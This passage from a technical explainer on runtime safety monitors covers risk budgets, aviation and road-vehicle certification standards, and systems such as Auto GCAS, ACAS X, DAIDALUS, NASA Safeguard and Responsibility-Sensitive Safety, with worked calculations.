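| 0.01% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |

If 1% of failures are shared, making the monitor ten times more reliable would reduce the total by less than 1%. Giving the monitor a separate sensor could reduce it far more.

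Testing can't easily show that the shared fraction is below about 0.09%, as the limit of 10⁻⁷ requires. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 hazardous outputs without a single shared failure. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ hazardous outputs per hour, that would require about 33 million flight hours. Simulation could produce hazardous outputs faster, but only from causes the engineers thought to include.

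Engineers therefore look for shared causes in the design, and ARP4761A describes three analyses for this. A zonal analysis considers equipment installed in the same place, such as two computers beneath one leaking pipe. A particular-risks analysis covers outside events such as fire, lightning and bird strikes. A common-mode analysis looks for shared designs, software, suppliers and maintenance errors.

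The budget must also include the chance that the monitor has already failed unnoticed. If the monitor's hardware fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and technicians test it every 100 hours, the average chance that it has already failed when needed is about ½ × 10⁻⁵ × 100, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. This is five times the total allowance of one failure in 10,000 demands. Testing before every two-hour flight reduces the chance to 10⁻⁵, provided the test exercises the path through the switch to the actuators.

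The risk calculation should also include false activations. If the monitor intervenes falsely once in 10,000 hours and one in a thousand of these interventions causes a hazardous event, false activations add 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, ten times the contribution from independent failures.

All these figures are assumed to illustrate the arithmetic. A regulator wouldn't accept 10⁻⁴ as a software failure rate merely because the developers had followed DO-178C. A budget like this is most useful for finding which assumption matters most.

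### How much credit the primary function should receive

ASTM disagrees with NASA's Brat and Pai about how much assurance the primary function still needs once a monitor protects it. ASTM presents runtime assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance", largely for practical reasons. Complex algorithms and off-the-shelf components are difficult to certify, and ASTM wants developers to be able to improve the primary function after certification without repeating most of the approval work.

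Brat and Pai hold that the primary function keeps all its assurance obligations. They argue that the applicant must demonstrate the safety of the integrated system, and that an assured primary function adds another layer of defence against harmful interactions between the system's parts. They also point to assurance problems with machine learning that runtime assurance does not solve. They cite "Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems" (2023), by Fenn, Nicholson, Pai and Wilkinson, which examines how familiar aviation architectures affect safety requirements when one component is learned. Pai co-wrote both works, so the second is not independent support for the first.

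The two sides are closer than their summaries suggest. The introduction in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, also allows runtime assurance "in combination with" design-time assurance. Under F3269-21, designers should not use a monitor to make up for a poor primary function. Brat and Pai consider this consistent with their own position, because an authority would use the usual assurance objectives to judge whether a design is poor. But the instruction is another "should", so an applicant could ignore it and still comply with every mandatory requirement.

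Nagarajan and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, drawn from a 2016 study of autopilots for light aircraft. The applicant can claim partial credit for any assurance work the primary function's developers have already done, rather than having to treat the function as a complete black box.

The risk budget supports Brat and Pai on one point. Suppose an unassured primary function produces hazardous outputs at 10⁻² per hour instead of 10⁻⁴. If 1% of those outputs have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, these shared failures alone occur at 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a better monitor can't reduce them. The applicant therefore needs evidence about the primary function's error rate even under ASTM's approach.

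The amount of further evidence that is reasonable depends on how completely the monitor covers the hazard. If a drone must stay inside a fence, a few measured quantities define a violation, and a monitor with its own position sensor can check whether each command would cause one. ASTM's case for credit is strong in that situation, but much weaker for a learned obstacle detector whose monitor recognises only some kinds of mistake, because nothing limits the mistakes the monitor misses.

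The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts similar reasoning for AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. EASA (2026) suggests that such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An airborne monitor rarely verifies outputs fully, because it usually checks only certain constraints.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

Neither the FAA nor EASA has a general rule that exempts monitored functions from assurance. Complying with F3269-21 doesn't automatically lead to approval either. The applicant and the authority must first agree that the standard is a suitable means of compliance for the particular aircraft.

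The FAA addresses AI safety through individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, as described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, favours existing safety processes wherever they suffice and starts with systems that stop learning before deployment. It also recommends introducing AI first in less critical functions and lower-risk operations. Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant record an agreed method in an "issue paper".

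Collins used this route for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A wrong recommendation has limited consequences because the pilot decides whether to follow it, and the function needed only level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance. The case is a useful precedent for learned software, but not for a monitor that protects against a catastrophe.

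EASA is writing general rules first. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and should provide a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026, applying the framework to the rules for particular aviation domains. EASA's summary for a conference in September 2026 lists the first notice but not the second.

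In June 2026 EASA also published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which guides applicants until formal rules exist (EASA, 2026). The proposal, open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human is remote or absent. These additions matter for runtime assurance because a monitor is most valuable when no one on board can intervene.

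According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only if they contain no items at level A or B and were trained on labelled examples before deployment. It also refuses to lower a component's level just because it is part of a larger system. For a catastrophic hazard, a level A monitor might allow the learned part to drop to level C under the SAE guidelines, which would bring it within EASA's limit, but it isn't clear that EASA would accept this. An independent monitor is a stronger argument for a lower level than being part of a larger system, but an applicant should settle the question before choosing the architecture.

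A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been developing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aviation systems that use machine learning. It is meant to cover what DO-178C does not, including how to manage training data and verify a trained model. Before applicants can rely on the published standard, authorities must recognise it as a means of compliance, as the FAA did for DO-178C.

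Drones can face lighter requirements. In Europe's "specific" category, operators assess the risk of each kind of mission, and the requirements on the aircraft depend on the result. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could reduce that risk by limiting where, how high, how fast or how long the drone flies.

### Road vehicles

Road vehicle standards give a monitor more credit than aviation standards do. ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. The grade depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A driverless car has no driver to regain control, so many of its hazards receive high grades.

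Engineers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts. The permitted pairs are C and A, B and B, or D and ordinary quality management. In the last pair, the monitor must meet ASIL D in full, and the primary function needs no special safety process for that requirement. Under aviation's guidelines, the primary function would still have to meet level C if the hazard were catastrophic.

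The division is valid only if each part can satisfy the original safety requirement by itself and the engineers show that no single fault can defeat both. A monitor that reads its obstacle list from the primary function's neural network would therefore not qualify. The limits on random hardware failures also stay at their ASIL D values.

ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous even when they work exactly as designed, a problem that ISO 26262 does not address. ISO 21448 calls this safety of the intended functionality. Engineers look for situations in which a sensor, an algorithm or a foreseeable misuse leads to harm without any fault, then reduce both the known dangerous situations and the chance that unknown ones remain. The Cruise accident falls largely under this standard, since Exponent found no contributing hardware failure or software fault. A monitor can also work as designed and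 still be unsafe, so its designers need to apply ISO 21448 to its assumptions as well as to the primary function. IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should consider.

UL 4600 requires the developer of an automated vehicle to produce a safety case for the whole vehicle, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim, and to have it independently assessed. The developer must also track measurements in service that could show a claim to be false. For a monitor, a useful measurement would be how often it intervenes compared with the rate given in the safety case. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a monitor or set a minimum performance on the road, so a complete safety case can still depend on a poor assumption if the assessors miss it.

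These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, scheduled a regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026. The draft regulation combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, track and road tests, and reports from vehicles in service. Countries that use the UN's type-approval system check a vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a federal regulator usually examines a monitor only after something has gone wrong. California requires a separate permit for driverless operation and suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the accident.

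## Monitors in aircraft: terrain, traffic and airspace limits

Most F-16 pilots who die in accidents fly a working aircraft into the ground, usually because they have lost consciousness or become disoriented. Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six warning systems meant to prevent this. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that none of them had changed the accident rate per flight hour. A warning can't rouse an unconscious pilot, and these systems often sounded so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Her team concluded that a successful system would have to take control automatically and almost never do so needlessly.

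### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS needs no extra sensors. Before take-off the pilot loads a digital map of ground elevations, and in flight the aircraft finds its position on the map using GPS and inertial navigation. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* describes how the computer simplifies the map so that it can check it quickly. It collects the elevation points in an area ahead of the aircraft, sorts them by distance and keeps only the highest at each distance. The resulting two-dimensional profile treats every ridge in the area as if it were directly in the flight path. This is a cautious assumption, and it causes some needless recoveries in narrow valleys.

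The computer then predicts the recovery in three phases:

1. During a short delay, the aircraft continues its present motion until the controls take effect.
2. The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, with the wings producing lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight.
3. The aircraft climbs away in a straight line.

The prediction accounts for weight, available thrust and what the aircraft is carrying. The recovery begins if the predicted path, with buffers for error, touches the terrain profile.

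A simple calculation shows why the trigger can't be a fixed height. If an aircraft at speed v in a dive of angle γ pulls 5 g at once and keeps its speed, it loses a height of

(v²/g) × ln((5 − cos γ)/4)

before it is level. At 400 knots this gives the following figures.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in each second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 470 ft | 340 ft |
| 45° | 1,000 ft | 480 ft |
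| 60° | 1,670 ft | 580 ft |
| 90° | 3,160 ft | 675 ft |

A trigger at 1,500 feet would be far too early for the 30-degree dive and too late for the 60-degree one. At 500 knots every pull-up takes 56% more height. An upside-down aircraft must also roll upright first, and it loses another 950 feet if the roll takes two seconds in a 45-degree dive. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude, keeping the recovery manoeuvre but dropping the terrain scan. A preset altitude is simpler to build but can't follow the shape of the ground.

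### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the mission, then prevent collisions. Skoog states the first as a rule to manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain that doing so won't make the situation worse.

The order makes sense when one compares how often a collision-avoidance system can help with how often it could do harm. Suppose 600 F-16s each fly 250 hours a year and the system saves one aircraft a year, which is about its record so far. That is one save per 150,000 flight hours. If false recoveries destroyed aircraft at the same rate, they would cancel the benefit, and hardly any pilot would leave the system on.

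According to Hobbs and colleagues, one harm the designers had in mind was that the inertial navigation system could fail and report the wrong attitude, and the "recovery" could then roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate integrity checks therefore run on the equipment Auto GCAS relies on, and a detected failure blocks the manoeuvre.

The system also withholds the manoeuvre in several normal situations. During aerial refuelling, a sudden pull-up could hit the tanker. At a very high angle of attack, the wing is already close to stalling, and a hard pull could put the aircraft out of control. Low speed also limits how hard the aircraft can pull up, because the wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed. A wing that stalls at 130 knots in level flight can't produce 5 g below about 290 knots. The system must tell the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for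 a recovery.

The landing interlock described earlier is the most problematic exclusion, because pilots also become disoriented on approach. An F-16 pilot died this way in the Middle East in December 2014, before his aircraft had the system. The system will miss more of these accidents if it switches off earlier in the approach.

### How pilots set the threshold

In 1995, researchers asked pilots to fly toward the ground to find out what counts as interference. The pilots used a range of dive angles, bank angles, speeds and g-loads, and each began an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing of the recovery and their anxiety. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the anxiety ratings helped identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

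The researchers measured each recovery by the time available, meaning the time left until an immediate pull-up would just scrape the ground. From the results, they chose 1.5 seconds as the design criterion. An automatic recovery that begins with less time than that is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Burns describes the same limit as 1.5 seconds from impact, which is different from having 1.5 seconds available. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft has 1.5 seconds available at about 1,720 feet, because it descends 720 feet in that time and needs another 1,000 feet for the pull-up. If it continued straight from 1,720 feet, it would hit the ground 3.6 seconds later.

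Earlier systems defined a nuisance by height. A time limit transfers more easily between aircraft because the predicted recovery already accounts for how sharply each one can turn. Lyons and colleagues report that the same limit suits all aircraft, provided the recovery is both late and aggressive. A gentle recovery would have to begin earlier, so a pilot would experience it as interference even if it were the only safe option.

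The designers aimed for activation with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. In the example, that leaves 120 to 380 feet of spare height to cover all errors in the map, navigation and autopilot. One purpose of the flight tests was therefore to measure how much error each contributed.

The test team simulated every run before flying it. In the air, they began with at least four seconds available, then reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew reached their comfort limit. *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. On the last flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without the system activating needlessly.

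Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the biggest reason they trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued two chevrons on the head-up display, which move together as a recovery approaches. But the chevrons show how close to the ground a pilot can go, and a pilot who trusted the system too much could use them to fly lower than before. The safety case depends on pilots flying as they did without the system.

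The low nuisance rate doesn't necessarily carry over to other aircraft. In an evaluation of one version for light aircraft, over 30% of flights had unnecessary activations, especially near airports, where aircraft normally fly close to the ground.

### What the record supports

Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in September 2014 and first prevented a crash that November, when it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack. The pilot was conscious and pulled up as well, reaching 7 g and recovering roughly 1,300 feet higher than he would have with the automatic manoeuvre alone.

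The manufacturer gives the highest count. The head of Lockheed Martin Israel has credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts probably date from different times, since AFRL had earlier reported 11 pilots and ten aircraft.

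AFRL also says that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 accidents of this type. Lyons and colleagues explain that the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents, so the figure describes the share of past accidents the system should have been able to stop, not its success rate in service.

The saves are too few to confirm a 98% success rate. Even if the system had succeeded in all of 12 emergencies, its true success rate could be as low as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. Demonstrating 98% would take 149 successes without a failure. The totals also count only successes. To estimate effectiveness, researchers would need the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground, including those lost while the system was off or inhibited. To estimate the harm from false recoveries, they would need the number of false recoveries and the hours flown.

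The individual saves are still strong evidence. In several, including one in May 2016, recordings show an aircraft diving at the ground with nobody recovering it. Taiwan's older F-16s don't yet have the system, and NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) attributes fatal crashes in 2020 and 2022 to pilots who lost consciousness under high g. In December 2025 another pilot passed out, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated radio calls woke him.

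A month later a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea, and many people blamed its lack of Auto GCAS. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against assuming this. Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it couldn't have acted if that computer had failed. If the same fault had also misled the pilot, this would be a common-cause failure.

### Extending it to other aircraft

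The system is mostly software, so it is cheap to add to aircraft with digital flight controls but hard to add to others. Taiwan's jets have analogue flight-control computers, which engineers must first convert to an analogue-digital hybrid. In January 2026 the defence minister hoped to finish the work by the end of 2027. The United States released new flight-control software for testing in July, but by October Taiwan's air force had moved completion to the end of 2028, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

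The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, five years earlier than planned. Its programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life. The US Navy is about to install it on its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets and EA-18G Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel has ordered it for its F-16s.

*Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) explored systems for heavy aircraft that choose among several escape paths. NASA meanwhile restructured the software so that engineers could adapt it to any type of vehicle. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* (Hook and Skoog) traces the aviation standard for runtime assurance to the drone research that followed.

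### When the obstacle is another aircraft

Unlike terrain, another aircraft moves, and its pilot may also try to avoid the collision, perhaps by turning the same way. The military system for this, Auto ACAS, therefore coordinates the two aircraft's escapes. Each fighter carries a pod that records training flights, and the pods continuously exchange possible escapes until the computers select a compatible pair. Because a pull-up could cause the collision, the system has nine manoeuvres: seven combinations of roll and pull, a push of the nose to pass below the other aircraft, and one that locks the controls so that a pilot whose present path is safe can't leave it.

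Designers who combine the ground and air systems must decide in advance how to resolve conflicts between them, because a manoeuvre that avoids one kind of collision can cause the other. AFRL has built and flown a combined version, Auto ICAS, but it needs a data link that works outside training, which AFRL says is the only technical gap keeping it out of service. The Pentagon projects that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040.

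Civil aircraft can't assume that the other aircraft carries such a pod. Airliners use TCAS II, which estimates the time to the closest approach and applies hand-written rules to tell the pilot to climb or descend. The FAA developed ACAS X to replace those rules with a table that a computer works out in advance:

1. Engineers divide encounters into a grid of states. For vertical advisories, a state consists of the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are closest horizontally, and the advisory now in force.
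2. They assign a very large cost to a near mid-air collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 vertically) and small costs to alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction.
3. Starting at the closest approach, the computer works backwards in time. For each state and each possible advisory, it calculates the average future cost, using probabilities for how both aircraft might move.
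4. In flight, the system looks up the costs for the present state about once a second, allows for uncertainty in the measurements, and issues the cheapest advisory. Often that is no advisory at all.

Suppose designers assign a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 10 to an alert. If an alert would cut the risk of collision from 0.3% to 0.05%, the expected penalty is 30 without the alert and 5 + 10 = 15 with it, so the system alerts. If an alert would cut the risk only from 0.05% to 0.01%, the expected penalty is 5 without the alert and 1 + 10 = 11 with it, so the system waits. The penalties set the balance between missed hazards and nuisance activations, as a threshold does in a simpler monitor.

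This approach can account for possibilities that a rule-writer would overlook, but nobody can check the resulting table by reading it. It holds millions of numbers, each computed from a long chain of averages, and a small change to one penalty can alter advisories in unexpected places.

### Checking the table against a proof

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues (2015) found a way to examine the table without tracing how the computer produced it. They used differential dynamic logic, the method behind the robot proof described earlier, to work out the regions in which each advisory is certain to keep two aircraft apart. They then compared these regions with the advisories in a development version of ACAS X.

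Their basic model assumes that the other aircraft holds a steady course and vertical speed, and that the pilot obeys the advisory after a delay, accelerating at no less than a set rate. For example, suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, reaching that rate takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. Climbing the remaining 61 feet to reach a 100-foot separation takes another 2.4 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe only if it comes at least about 10.5 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally.

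The comparison produced counterexamples, states in which a pilot could obey the table's advisory and still come too close to the other aircraft. Not all of them are necessarily faults, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. The researchers therefore also worked out which advisories are "safeable", meaning that a later one could still keep the aircraft apart. Counterexamples can also arise because the table minimises an average penalty and may accept a bad outcome that its probabilities make very unlikely, whereas the proof allows no exceptions within its assumptions. For each counterexample, the developers must decide whether the state is too rare to matter or the penalties are wrong.

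### A geometric alternative

NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) uses geometry that an engineer can check by hand. Let s be the other aircraft's position relative to one's own and v its relative velocity. If both fly straight, they are closest after

t = −(s · v)/(v · v),

and their distance then is the length of s + tv.

Suppose another aircraft is four nautical miles ahead of a drone and half a nautical mile (about 3,040 feet) to one side, and the gap is closing at 240 knots. They will be closest in 60 seconds, when they are about 3,040 feet apart. American standards for large drones define "well clear" using distances of 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, together with a time limit. If the two aircraft are at the same height, they will not stay well clear. DAIDALUS repeats the calculation for other headings, speeds and climb rates, then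 shows the remote pilot which ranges would keep the aircraft clear. A drone flying at 100 knots could gain the extra 960 feet of sideways distance in 60 seconds by turning five or six degrees away from the other aircraft.

NASA researchers proved the core algorithms correct in a theorem prover and tested the software against the proved versions. The proof covers the calculation, but not the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. If that aircraft turns towards the drone, the software recalculates from the new velocity, with less time left.

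DAIDALUS and ACAS X mostly work at different ranges, so a drone may use both. DAIDALUS helps the remote pilot stay well clear of other aircraft about a minute before a potential conflict, while ACAS X issues collision advisories in the last tens of seconds. Either system may be limited to advising the pilot. They meet the stricter definition of runtime assurance used by Hobbs and colleagues only when the aircraft carries out the manoeuvre without waiting for a pilot.

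Airports are difficult for both, since aircraft there fly close together and turn often. In 2026 Reliable Robotics completed FAA-contracted tests of a detect-and-avoid system built on ACAS X, AVweb reports. The tests included simulations with the real hardware and scripted encounters around Hollister Municipal Airport in California. The company says the tests helped confirm how ACAS X changes its behaviour between cruising flight and the airspace around airports. It has given the data to the two RTCA committees that write the standards for detect-and-avoid and collision avoidance. Scripted encounters are suitable for checking this change in behaviour, but they can't establish how often the system would fail in ordinary traffic.

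### Keeping a drone inside a boundary

Like terrain, airspace limits don't move, and no other pilot is involved, so keeping a drone within them is the simplest of these problems to compute. NASA's Safeguard is a small unit that rides on a drone, finds its own position and works independently of the autopilot. Operators load the areas the drone must stay inside and those it must avoid. Safeguard warns when the drone approaches a limit, so the autopilot or pilot can turn back. If the drone continues, the unit cuts power to the motors.

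A drone without power doesn't stop where it is, so Safeguard continuously predicts where it would come down. Ignoring air resistance, a multirotor in level flight at speed v and height h lands at a distance of

v√(2h/g).

If a drone loses power at a height of 50 metres while flying at 15 m/s, it falls for 3.2 seconds and travels 48 metres. Half a second of delay adds 7.5 metres, so the unit must cut the power at least 55.5 metres before the boundary. A hovering drone can go much closer. The buffer must also allow for wind and any upward speed, which carry the drone further. The formula doesn't work for a drone with wings, which may glide. If it glides ten metres forward for each metre of height lost, it would cover 500 metres from the same height, so its designers need another way of bringing it down.

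The monitor must also check whether the predicted landing point is inside a polygonal boundary. A common method draws a line outwards from the point and counts the sides it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. If the line passes through a corner, a careless program may count two crossings instead of one and give the wrong answer. NASA researchers have proved versions of such tests correct, taking rounding errors into account.

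Cutting the power is a reliable backup manoeuvre because it needs almost nothing else to work. Its terminal safe state is a wreck on the ground, which is safe only if the operator has kept people out of the area, and a false activation destroys a healthy drone. This can be acceptable for a pilotless aircraft because the people to protect are outside the boundary. Holding the limit therefore matters more than saving the aircraft, which is the reverse of the priorities in Auto GCAS.

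European rules follow the same reasoning. In the "specific" category, the operator defines an operational volume for the flight and a ground risk buffer around it, where a failing drone may come down. EASA's basic requirement is that no probable failure takes the drone out of the operational volume. Where more people would be at risk beyond it, the enhanced requirements set three further conditions:

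- The chance of leaving the volume must be below 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.
- No single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer.
- Developers must follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could do so.

A newer edition of the risk method grades containment as low, medium or high instead. An independent unit like Safeguard helps meet the second condition, because an autopilot fault alone can no longer take the drone out of its permitted area.

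A common rule of thumb is to make the buffer as wide as the drone's maximum height. By the formula above, this is enough only up to a speed of √(gh/2), which is about 24 m/s at 120 metres. A faster drone could land outside the buffer even if its power went off exactly at the edge of the operational volume, although air resistance would reduce the horizontal distance it travels as it falls.

### How the three compare

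| | Terrain | Traffic | Airspace limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Own recovery path over a stored map | Paths of two aircraft, one of them outside the system's control | Point where an unpowered drone would land |
| Backup manoeuvre | Roll level and pull up at 5 g | Climb, descend or turn, often flown by a pilot | Cut the power |
| Proof | Mainly simulation and flight tests | Geometry proved for DAIDALUS; table checked against a proved model for ACAS X | Boundary tests proved; landing point depends on a model of the fall |
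| Operational evidence | 12 aircraft saved, no published rate of misses | Flight tests, including the scripted encounters of 2026 | Flight tests on small drones |

Auto GCAS has the best operational record, although it has the least formal proof. The traffic algorithms have the most thorough mathematical analysis, but their predictions depend on what another pilot will do, which no proof can establish. A designer who has a choice should therefore prefer constraints involving stationary hazards, such as terrain. Where that isn't possible, the designer should get the other vehicle to cooperate, as Auto ACAS does.

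## Monitors in road vehicles: safe distance and trajectory checks

A car's monitor rarely deals with a stationary hazard or with another vehicle that cooperates with it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car in the middle lane of a busy road, surrounded by other vehicles. The car cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it, and can avoid such situations only by staying off the road. A road monitor can therefore guarantee only that the car will not cause a collision while other road users keep within stated limits.

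Engineers set those limits in two ways. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, calculates a safe distance from a few assumed values, such as how hard the car in front can brake. Online verification computes every place that other road users could lawfully reach in the next few seconds, then checks whether the car's planned path conflicts with any of them.

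### The safe following distance

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula. Suppose a car travels at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is accelerating.

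During its response time ρ, the rear car accelerates at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, so it needs the same stopping distance as the car heading for a wall. But the front car, unlike a wall, moves forward while it stops. It brakes at b_max at most, so it covers at least v_f²/(2b_max). The gap between the two cars must therefore be at least

d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

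or zero if the result is negative.

In this example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at an assured 4 m/s², while the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres while it responds and 120.1 metres while it brakes, and the front car covers 56.25 metres, so the required gap is about 79 metres. The table shows how this gap depends on the rear car's assured braking, along with the maximum number of five-metre cars that could pass in one lane at that spacing.

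| Assured braking | Required gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 | 2,450 |
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 | 1,280 |
| 3 m/s² | 119 m | 4.0 | 870 |

The two-second rule gives a gap of 60 metres at this speed. Under the other assumptions, that is enough only if the rear car can brake at about 4.8 m/s² or more.

### The proper response

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d_min. The rear car must then make a "proper response", which is the backup manoeuvre in this design. It may keep accelerating at a rate of up to a during the response time, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must brake no harder than b_max.

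Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this response never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead keeps to its limit and does not roll backwards. They extend the proof to roads with several lanes, where no collisions occur if every car responds properly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, explains that such proofs are possible because the condition depends only on present positions and speeds, yet guarantees safety from then on.

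Cars also need a safe distance sideways. If two neighbouring cars may each accelerate sideways towards the other at 1 m/s² for half a second and then slow at the same rate until the sideways movement stops, each moves 0.25 metres. They therefore need half a metre between them, plus a small allowance for normal wobble within a lane. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When one car cuts in just ahead of another, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, and the car cutting in must stop moving sideways.

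RSS also addresses the earlier problem of a car caught between an obstacle and a lorry, where braking to satisfy one constraint violates the other. It makes each driver responsible for the gap in front, so the car's only duty to the lorry behind is not to brake harder than b_max. The monitor can then calculate the highest permitted acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately and stay within the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would no longer work if a car also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind, since that duty could contradict the duty to brake. Under the simpler rule, the lorry may still hit the car, although the lorry's driver would be at fault.

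### A proof with the wrong numbers

The proof holds for any parameter values, so the protection depends on whether the chosen values are true. Suppose the rear car keeps its 79 metres because its monitor assumes braking of 4 m/s², but a wet road limits it to 3 m/s². It hits the stationary front car at 15.5 m/s, half its speed when it began to brake. If the rear car's brakes work as assumed but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the impact speed is about 9.5 m/s.

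Very cautious values would solve this but make the monitor less useful. If the monitor assumed no limit on the front car's braking, the formula would treat every car ahead as already stationary, and the gap in the example would be 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that normal traffic couldn't flow this way. They argue that regulators should decide which assumptions are reasonable, and that the values may differ between human and automated drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

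In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how far the physical world departs from the RSS formula. Their criticism came from inside the project and aimed to check and improve RSS. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and paid for the research.

The first problem Koopman and colleagues found was a case the original derivation doesn't cover. The derivation assumes that the rear car's assured braking is weaker than the front car's maximum braking, so the cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped. If the rear car has the better brakes, they may be closest in between. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car's assured braking is 8 m/s² and the front car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², the formula requires no gap. But the rear car gains 1.9 metres on the front car before its speed drops to match, so a gap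 of one metre would end in a collision. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for such cases.

The physical difficulties are harder to remove. On a 6% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s², which raises the required gap from 79 metres to about 95. In a bend, the tyres must steer and brake with the same grip, so a car whose tyres can produce 6 m/s² has only about 4.5 left for braking if it is using 4 to turn. Worn brakes, cold tyres or wet discs can weaken the rear car's braking, while better tyres or a driver who presses the pedal harder can shorten the front car's stop. Two cars on the same snowy road may have different grip because one is in the cleared wheel tracks and the other is slightly to the side.

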